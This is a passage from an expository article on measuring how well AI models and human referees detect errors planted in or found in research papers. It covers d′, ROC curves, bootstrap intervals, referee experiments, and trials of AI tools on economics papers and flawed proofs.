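Brady and colleagues show that J and d′ can both be wrong in the same case. In their example, Tim recognises 90% of the pictures he has seen but also claims to recognise 50% of new ones. John's figures are 80% and 15%. John scores higher on both measures, which suggests he has the better memory. But when Tim answers more cautiously, he recognises 85% of the old pictures and claims to recognise only 10% of the new ones, and both rates are better than John's. Tim and John are invented, but the numbers are based on a real memory experiment.

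The equal-spread assumption seems doubtful for planted errors. Some altered tables contain a glaring reversal and others a slight one, so suspicion probably varies more among altered tables than among originals. If it varies 1.5 times as much, the same evaluator could have a d′ of about 1.5 when it flags strictly (catching 50% of altered tables with 7% false alarms) but only 1.0 when it flags freely (catching 84% with 50% false alarms). This unequal spread inflates d′ for models that rarely object, such as o1.

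There is some evidence of unequal spread in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its answer as the level of evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, and the two models tuned to follow instructions showed a larger imbalance than people usually do in memory tests. These results are a reason to check the assumption of equal spread when models judge economics tables, but that is a different task and the assumption may hold there.

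### Asking for a rating

The designer can check by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. Here are invented ratings for 20 altered summaries and the 20 originals they came from:

| Rating | Altered | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly unsound | 8 | 2 |
| Probably unsound | 6 | 4 |
| Probably sound | 4 | 6 |
| Certainly sound | 2 | 8 |

The designer can now try three thresholds on the same answers:

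| What counts as a flag | Detection rate | False alarm rate | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly unsound | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Probably unsound or worse | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Anything but certainly sound | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.03 |

For this evaluator, J changes but d′ hardly does, so the assumptions behind d′ fit well. If d′ had fallen steadily down the table, the spreads would probably be unequal.

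Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen altered summary gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen original, counting ties as half. Here the area is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating the area doesn't require assuming normal distributions, so it is the safest single measure of discrimination when ratings are available.

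Repeated runs could also supply a rough rating. A table that o1 flagged in nine of its ten runs would presumably have a worse rating than one it flagged in two. Raising the number of runs needed to count a table as flagged, from one in ten to two and so on, would trace an ROC curve for each model, but the published results tables don't break the answers down this way.

Changing the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is not a good substitute. Cacioli expected a higher temperature to move only the threshold, but the area under the curve also rose, even as the models gave fewer correct answers.

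### Converting a forced choice

Forced-choice scores need converting before anyone compares them with yes/no results. The evaluator in a forced choice compares two levels of suspicion, and random variation in both affects the comparison. This makes the spread of the difference √2 times as large, so

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

A forced-choice score of 80% gives a d′ of 1.19. With a neutral threshold, a yes/no evaluator with the same d′ would catch 72% of altered items and wrongly flag 28% of unaltered ones. On BrainBench, the language models' score of 81.4% converts to a d′ of about 1.26, and the neuroscientists' 63.4% to about 0.48.

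The conversion assumes that the two items vary independently, but the two versions of a summary share everything except the planted error. Comparing them cancels out anything else that looks suspicious, so a d′ from matched pairs probably overstates how well the evaluator would judge single papers.

Brady and colleagues want forced choice to become the default in memory research. For tasks that must present one item at a time, as a journal's task would, they recommend drawing ROC curves.

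### Ten runs are not ten papers

All of these scores depend on which papers the designer picked. With one answer to each of 28 altered summaries, a detection rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 84%. A false alarm rate of 11% on 28 originals has an interval of about 4% to 28%.

Running the model ten times on each summary produces 280 answers. Treating them as 280 separate items would shrink the first interval to between 64% and 75%, which is far too narrow because repeated answers to the same summary aren't independent. A model that can't explain why people pay to live away from a chemical plant will tend to make the same mistake each time it is given the same table.

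Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. With n items and K answers to each,

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance between runs / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. The ANOVA in the spatial econometrics study puts the average variance between runs at 0.09 on the coefficient question. If that figure holds for GPT-4o's answers to altered summaries, the approximate margins of error on its detection rate would be:

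| Altered summaries | Runs of each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | ±17 points |
| 28 | 10 | ±13 points |
| 28 | Unlimited | ±13 points |
| 56 | 1 | ±12 points |

Running the test more than ten times adds almost nothing. Doubling the number of papers from 28 to 56 and running each once would give a slightly smaller margin of error with a fifth of the answers, but preparing 28 more summaries by hand is much more work than repeating the test.

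Setting the temperature to zero would make the runs agree, but Miller advises against it. An evaluator that objects to a table in six runs out of ten might then object every time, and one that objects in four might never object. The answers would look more consistent, but the differences between items would grow. If the model gives its verdict without writing an assessment first, reading off the probability it assigns to "unsound" is a better way to remove the variation. That probability can also serve as a rating.

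Small samples make d′ especially unstable, because z changes fastest near 0% and 100%. On coefficients, o1 gave ten answers per paper and flagged about 3% of its answers on originals, which is fewer than ten flags in total. If it had flagged one more original in all ten runs, its false alarm rate would have risen to about 6.5% and its d′ would have dropped from 1.94, the highest score, to about 1.6, behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat-V3. An evaluator with no false alarms has an infinite d′, so researchers usually add half a flag to the count and one item to the total before calculating.

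### Resampling by paper

The answers in a planted-error test come in groups, with ten runs for each summary and two summaries for each paper. Miller found that accounting for groups made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test, where many questions referred to the same passage, but only 10% larger on another.

A method called the bootstrap handles the groups without a special formula. For the spatial econometrics study, it would work like this:

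1. Draw 28 papers at random from the 28, allowing repeats, so that some papers appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each paper drawn, take both versions and all ten runs.
3. Calculate the detection rate, the false alarm rate, J or any other score from this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

Resampling single answers instead of whole papers would repeat the mistake of counting the 280 items as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason.

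Zubeldia and colleagues resampled their papers 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in their results. In astrophysics, where they had 177 errors in 15 papers, the intervals for a system's overall detection rate were mostly plus or minus five to nine percentage points. The intervals for a single type of error were often much wider. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 with the long prompt caught 55% of the mathematical errors, plus or minus 16 points. A ranking of systems on one type of error in one field is therefore quite uncertain.

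### Comparing two evaluators

When two evaluators read the same summaries, they can be compared much more precisely than by looking at their separate intervals. Suppose evaluator A catches 20 of 28 altered summaries and evaluator B catches 14. If they had read different papers, the 21-point gap would have a margin of error of about 25 points, and A might have had easier papers.

But suppose A and B read the same 28 summaries, and A caught everything B caught plus six more. The 22 summaries on which they agree don't help show which is better. A won on all of the other six. If the two were equally good, six results would all go the same way only about 3% of the time, so A's lead is probably real.

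The astrophysics results show the same effect. Skepthical led GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by 9.3 points, but each system's detection rate had a margin of error of more than six points, so the intervals overlap. The difference was still statistically significant when Zubeldia and colleagues resampled the papers and compared both systems on each new set.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating a single detection rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models across many tests and found that, once the models were paired by question, run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation between questions. Averaging several runs therefore helps a lot. On a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowered this to 8 points,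 and averaging the runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

The spatial econometrics study appears to follow this pattern. The margins below are rough estimates, based on its ANOVA, for the difference in J between two typical models on coefficients. They don't account for the models' differences in leniency or any link between the two versions of a paper.

| Method | 95% margin on the difference in J |
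|---|---|
| Paired, one run | ±0.25 |
| Unpaired, ten runs | ±0.20 |
| Paired, ten runs | ±0.15 |

Even with the best method, GPT-4o's leads of 0.10 over o1 and 0.13 over Llama could easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.23 over DeepSeek-R1 probably isn't. The study can distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but not the first few models from one another.

Telling similar evaluators apart takes a much larger test. If one evaluator catches 70% of alterations and another catches 60%, the standard approximation gives about 350 altered summaries per evaluator for an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the two read different papers. If they read the same papers and disagree on a fifth of them, about 150 summaries are enough.

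Comparing many evaluators makes false positives more likely. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. One solution is to start with a single test of whether the models differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a form of ANOVA that does this and gives the same answer as the ordinary paired test when there are only two models. Another solution is to compare every pair but require stronger evidence for each difference. *evalci* does this automatically and adjusts for all the comparisons, including any that a researcher might leave out of the report.

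## From a test score to human referees and real papers

A detection rate of 70% may be impressive or poor, depending on how many of the same errors human referees would catch. Most tests of AI evaluators leave out that comparison. BrainBench included it, but the task was to choose between two abstracts, which is different from refereeing a manuscript. The best evidence on whole manuscripts comes from medical journals, which were planting errors in papers to test referees long before large language models existed.

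### How much human referees miss

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reported on a fictitious manuscript they had written. It described a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine better than a placebo, and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The journal sent it to all 262 of its reviewers. The abstract appears in Sullivan's *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* (2024).

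The same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They tested whether referees would do better if they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a difference. The results were also no different for a group that didn't know it was part of a study.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers between papers. Training had only a slight effect. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

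| Manuscript | Reports | Errors counted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine trial, 1998 | 203 | 10 major | 34% |
| *BMJ* paper, 1998 | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| *BMJ* papers, 2008 | 418 to 522 each | 9 major | 29%, 30% and 33% |

So the typical referee missed at least two-thirds of the serious errors. Many still reached a sensible verdict. Of the 199 who made a recommendation on the migraine paper, 117 wanted to reject it and only 15 to accept it. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. But 68% of the referees did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

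Referees may also notice more than they write down. One who had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. Such a referee would score three out of eight, even though they had told the editors everything they needed to make a decision. Open reports from AI evaluators pose the same problem, though a model has less reason to stop early.

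### Referees and unwelcome results

Emerson and colleagues (2010) gave referees manuscripts that differed only in their results. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery and wrote it up in two versions. The positive version found an advantage for one treatment, and the other found no clear difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, both contained the same five errors in the same places. Doctors at the time disagreed about which treatment was better, so neither result was absurd.

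Two orthopaedics journals sent the manuscripts to 238 reviewers, and 210 replied. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the other version 80.0% of the time. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, and they gave the positive version's methods section higher marks even though the wording was identical in both. The preference was clear at one journal, where the recommendation rates were 98% and 71%. At the other journal they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

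A referee who prefers significant results, like a model that expects every cause to have an effect, would score well on tables altered to make significant results insignificant. A test designer could expose this bias by including some papers that originally found no significant effect and altering them to report one.

### Medical referees and economists

These figures are a weak guide to how well economists would do. The medical referees reviewed clinical trials, in which many mistakes break well-known rules. *BMJ* reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Most economics papers analyse data that don't come from randomised experiments, so a referee has to judge whether the comparison is fair without a rule that settles it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the *BMJ* reviewers in the training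 experiment spent just under two hours on a paper. An economist might spend longer on a paper with a hundred pages of appendices, or might skip the appendices.

The number of errors in each manuscript also complicates the comparison. On the first *BMJ* paper of 2008, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, about 95% of them would have caught at least one. If the paper had contained only one error, 29% would have caught it. Reviewers evidently varied in ability, though, because the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, and equally able reviewers would have produced about 1.4.

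No referee in these experiments received a clean manuscript, so there is no false alarm rate for humans and no way to calculate how well they told flawed papers from clean ones. The four models that Hamroun tested on single flaws in science and medical articles caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. That range includes every human figure in the table, but the models and the referees read different papers containing different errors.

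The closest thing to a human baseline for economists is the handful of sign predictions that three professors made for *EconCausal*. A proper baseline would take fairly little work when the items are short summaries. If three specialists read each summary to help set its label, as suggested earlier, their answers could also serve as the baseline, as long as each specialist's answers are scored against a label set by the other two.

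### Errors that show in a table

A planted-error test is also weak evidence of how well an evaluator handles real papers unless the planted errors resemble the ones economists make. Some real errors are easy to count because they leave a contradiction in the published table. For *Statistical reporting errors in economics*, Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that reads regression tables from journal websites, recalculates each coefficient's significance and compares it with the asterisks printed in the table. They applied it to 578,132 tests in 3,746 articles published between 1998 and 2016.

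They call an error strong if the asterisks and the numbers conflict on whether a result is significant at all, by the article's own standard. One example is a coefficient with asterisks but a t-statistic of 0.77. Only 0.46% of tests had strong errors, but an article can contain hundreds of tests, and 30.89% of articles had at least one strong error. That share fell to 14.88% when they counted only the tests likely to concern an article's main hypotheses.

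The errors tended to make results look significant when they weren't. Some authors may have rounded a p-value in their own favour. Bruns and colleagues think most errors were not conscious fraud. A simpler explanation is that people copy numbers by hand and are less likely to double-check a result they hoped for. The program misread 1.2% of the tests in a random check, which is higher than the error rate of 0.46%, but Bruns and colleagues checked the data by hand and removed implausible cases before calculating their results.

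A summary that includes the table would reveal every one of these errors. A careless test designer creates the same contradiction by deleting asterisks, so a designer who removes every contradiction that arithmetic can expose also removes a common type of real error from the test. The *American Economic Review* prevents these errors by banning asterisks.

The figures also cast doubt on the "sound" labels. If the 28 spatial econometrics papers were typical of the articles Bruns and colleagues studied, about four would have a strong error in a main test.

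### Errors that only the data or code reveal

Other problems come to light only when someone reruns the analysis. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) did this for 79 economics and 31 political science articles, all from journals that require authors to share their data and code. They reproduced the published results about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, some of the data or code was missing, the code didn't run, or it produced different numbers.

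The teams then made other reasonable choices, such as adding control variables or dropping outliers. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The rate was lowest, at 45%, when a team changed how it measured the outcome, though that figure comes from only 96 reanalyses. The dispute over minimum wages and employment is partly about how to measure the outcome, specifically whether to divide employment by the current population.

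In 7.44% of all reanalyses, the effect changed direction. That figure includes estimates that were never significant, and an estimate close to zero changes sign easily, so it doesn't mean that 7% of published signs are wrong. The sample also isn't random, and the journals' strict rules on sharing probably make it better than average. Still, these reversals show one way a real paper can report the opposite sign from the one another competent team would find. A summary contains only the version the authors chose, so an evaluator can't see that the sign depends on that choice. The reproduction teams needed 13 working days on average, and the more experienced teams found more results that didn't hold up.

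An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

One such mistake changed the sign of a finding. The economist Michael Wiebe found ten problems in a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti, which asks whether inventors are more productive in larger clusters. He describes them in *Can AI do replications?*. One part of the paper tests whether patents from larger clusters receive more citations. The text describes the outcome as the logarithm of citations, but zero has no logarithm, so the code adds a tiny number first:

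log(citations + 0.00001)

With this formula, a patent with no citations scores −11.5, one with a single citation scores 0, and one with ten scores 2.3. The step from zero to one therefore counts five times as much as the step from one to ten, which can reverse a result. Suppose ten patents from a small cluster have one citation each, while ten from a large cluster include eight with four citations and two with none.

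| Average | Small cluster | Large cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1.0 | 3.2 | +2.2 |
| log(citations + 1) | 0.69 | 1.29 | +0.60 |
| log(citations + 0.00001) | 0.00 | −1.19 | −1.19 |

The two uncited patents outweigh the other eight, so the large cluster appears to do worse. The formula also flips the sign of the estimate in Moretti's data. A reader of the paper would see only "log citations", not the formula.

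At least one of the ten problems could be found without reading the code. Moretti controls for the number of inventors on each patent's team. Wiebe objects that larger clusters may raise output partly by making larger teams possible, in which case holding team size constant hides some of the effect. An evaluator could raise this objection from a list of variables, so a summary can test this kind of judgment.

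| Real problem | Would a summary reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Asterisks that contradict the standard error | Yes, through arithmetic |
| A lost minus sign, as in Tol's climate table | Yes, if theory predicts the sign |
| A control variable that absorbs part of the effect | Often, from the list of variables |
| A tiny number added before taking logarithms | Only if the resulting sign looks odd |
| A result that depends on how the authors measured the outcome | No, it takes the data |

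A reversed sign in a summary is most like the lost minus sign. Nobody seems to know how common that mistake is. Most problems that reproduction teams report are further down the table, and a good score on summaries is weak evidence that an evaluator would catch them.

Wiebe tested two OpenAI models and Refine, a commercial AI tool that checks research papers, on his ten problems. For each problem, he gave the OpenAI models the paper and the relevant code, and graded their answers out of ten. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.9 and Refine averaged 2.3. All three found that an instrument was built from unsorted data, which made the code calculate changes between different cities, but only GPT-5.2 found the problem with the logarithm.

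The two OpenAI models did well on different problems, and taking the better grade on each problem would give an average of 7.2. Refine's low score isn't a fair measure of the tool, because its makers didn't design it to check code and it had to read everything at once, whereas Wiebe pointed the other models to one result at a time. Both OpenAI models are now old, and Wiebe ran each test only once. He also counted only missed problems, so the results don't show how many unfounded objections came with the correct ones.

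### Four flawed proofs

Economic theory papers have no regression table for a summary to reproduce, and an error in one is usually a gap in a proof. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested AI tools on four published theory papers, each containing an error he had helped to find or correct. He asked whether the main result was right and, if a tool missed the problem, steered it towards the flaw.

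The most important case is a 1985 paper on asset price bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize. One of its propositions relies on the claim that the interest rate must settle at a particular level as a certain quantity shrinks to zero. That doesn't follow, because the interest rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital falls to zero. The paper had more than 2,000 citations when Pham and Toda published a counterexample in *Econometrica* in May 2026.

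Here is how the models answered the opening question about each paper:

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Proof is sound | Proposition is correct | Result is correct, proof not fully rigorous |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Proof is sound | Essentially correct, one step not fully justified | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
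| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Proof is sound | Proof is correct | Found the main gaps |

The Gemini model was 3.5 Flash for the first three papers and 3.1 Pro for the last. Toda also tried Refine on Tirole's paper, which cost $50. It raised several issues, which he considered nitpicking, and missed the flaw.

Toda's results show that no model found a true error in Tirole's paper without substantial human guidance, but his abstract goes too far in claiming this for every paper. The proof in Narayana Kocherlakota's 1992 paper assumes that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT Pro immediately identified this as false, gave a counterexample that swings back and forth ever more slowly, and repaired the proof more elegantly than the published correction.

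But Toda's question named the proposition to check, so the AI didn't have to search the whole paper. For Miao and Wang's paper, he also explained the standard definition of a bubble and asked whether the paper's model met it. An editor who doesn't suspect an error couldn't give such hints.

The tools' responses differed more once Toda pointed to the weak step in Tirole's proof. ChatGPT Pro identified the gap after one pointed question and, several prompts later, produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Refine also produced a counterexample, through its chat function, but left out some details. Claude acknowledged the gap but couldn't construct a counterexample, and after Toda supplied the key formula, its solution violated one of the proposition's assumptions. Gemini continued to defend the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction.

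A concession under pressure is weak evidence that a model understands an error, since the model might also concede if someone challenged a correct step. All four papers contained errors, so the experiment can't show how often models would wrongly concede. A counterexample is much better evidence because a reader can check it.

The models may also have memorized some of the corrections. The correction to Kocherlakota's paper came out in 2023 and the one to Toda's own paper with John Stachurski in 2020, so ChatGPT Pro's quick success on these two could reflect recall. Tirole's paper is the case least likely to involve recall. Toda ran the ChatGPT Pro test on 29 May 2026 with web search and memory switched off, and the model's counterexample differed from the published one. A working paper with the correction had been online since July 2025, so it might have been in the model's training data.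 Even if it was, the model apparently didn't use it, because it first endorsed the result.

All four errors also got past human referees. Toda counts ten reviewers and advisers who assessed his paper with Stachurski for four journals, and he believes none of them read the proof. He concludes that a competent person working with a leading model would probably do better than a typical referee. That seems plausible, but he already knew where each flaw was, so he has not shown how well someone without that knowledge would do. He also picked papers whose errors had survived review, so we can't tell from them how many errors referees catch.

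These results date from late May and early June 2026. Toda warns that the models might behave differently within months, and AI has made large advances in mathematics since then. The models he tested missed the error in Tirole's proof, but newer ones might find it.

### How many flags would be right

Precision depends on the mix of items, and most papers at a journal don't contain the error the evaluator is looking for. In the spatial econometrics test about half the summaries were altered. Suppose that 5% of the papers a journal receives have a main coefficient with the wrong sign, and that the evaluator has GPT-4o's rates from that test, 70% detection and 11% false alarms. Out of 1,000 papers:

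- 50 contain the error, and the evaluator flags 35 of them.
- 950 do not, and it flags about 105 of those.

It raises about 140 flags and 35 are right, or one in four. In general, if b is the share of papers with the error, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The 5% is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Papers with the error | Flags per 1,000 papers | Correct flags | Share correct |
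|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 7 | 6% |
| 5% | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| 15% | 199 | 105 | 53% |

A flag still raises the chance that a paper contains the error from 5% to 25%, and a pass lowers it to under 2%. A flag is therefore a good reason to take a second look at a paper, but not to reject it.

When errors are rare, cutting false alarms improves the share of correct flags much more than raising detection does. On the same test, OpenAI's o1 caught only 52% of the altered tables but flagged only 3% of the originals. If 5% of a journal's papers had the error, o1 would flag about 55 of every 1,000 papers, and 26 of those flags, nearly half, would be right. But it would miss 24 errors instead of 15. The advantage is also uncertain, because if o1 had flagged one more original in the test, the estimated share of correct flags at the journal would fall to 30%.

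Real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones. If GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 30% on real papers and its false alarm rate stayed at 11%, only one flag in eight would be right. But some of the false alarms would point to real problems of another kind, which an author might be glad to hear about.

### How economics journals use Refine

The American Economic Association's agreement with Refine limits the damage a false alarm can do. Rousseau told members in August 2026 that the journals will run the tool on papers that have received an invitation to revise and resubmit, or that editors are seriously considering for one. The journals will use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors receive the comments and decide which ones to act on.

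Suppose a journal instead rejected every paper that the evaluator in the example flagged. Out of 1,000 submissions, it would turn away about 105 sound papers to stop 35 flawed ones. If it used the evaluator only at the revision stage, on 100 papers of which 5% had the error, it would get about 14 flags, and three or four would be right. The share of correct flags is the same, but a wrong flag now takes some of an author's time rather than preventing a publication. The author also knows the data and can often tell within minutes whether a comment has merit.

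Authors have an interest in their own results, which weakens this arrangement. An author whose main coefficient has the wrong sign may dismiss the comment that points this out, much as referees in the antibiotics experiment overlooked more errors when the result was positive. An editor could reduce the risk by requiring a short answer to any comment that affects the main finding.

The Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*, now uses Refine too, according to the company's announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). When the journal conditionally accepted Pham and Toda's correction of Tirole, the editor ran their paper through Refine and asked for their reaction to the report. Toda found it sophisticated but noticed incorrect statements.

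There is little public evidence on how accurate Refine's comments are. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* quotes Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, as telling the *Financial Times* that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already reviewed. That is believable, given that Bruns and colleagues found a contradiction between asterisks and numbers in 31% of articles. But Golub has a stake in the product, and an editor can't work out how much to trust the tool without knowing what counts as a problem or how many of its comments were wrong.

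Authors in the Association's pilot overwhelmingly favoured using the tool, which suggests that they found enough of the comments useful to put up with the others. However, they could not report errors that both they and Refine had missed. Rousseau also promises that nobody will use the papers to train, fine-tune or evaluate any machine learning model. This protects unpublished work, but it appears to rule out a planted-error test on the manuscripts that Refine checks for the Association, so anyone who wants to measure Refine's detection rate will have to use other papers.
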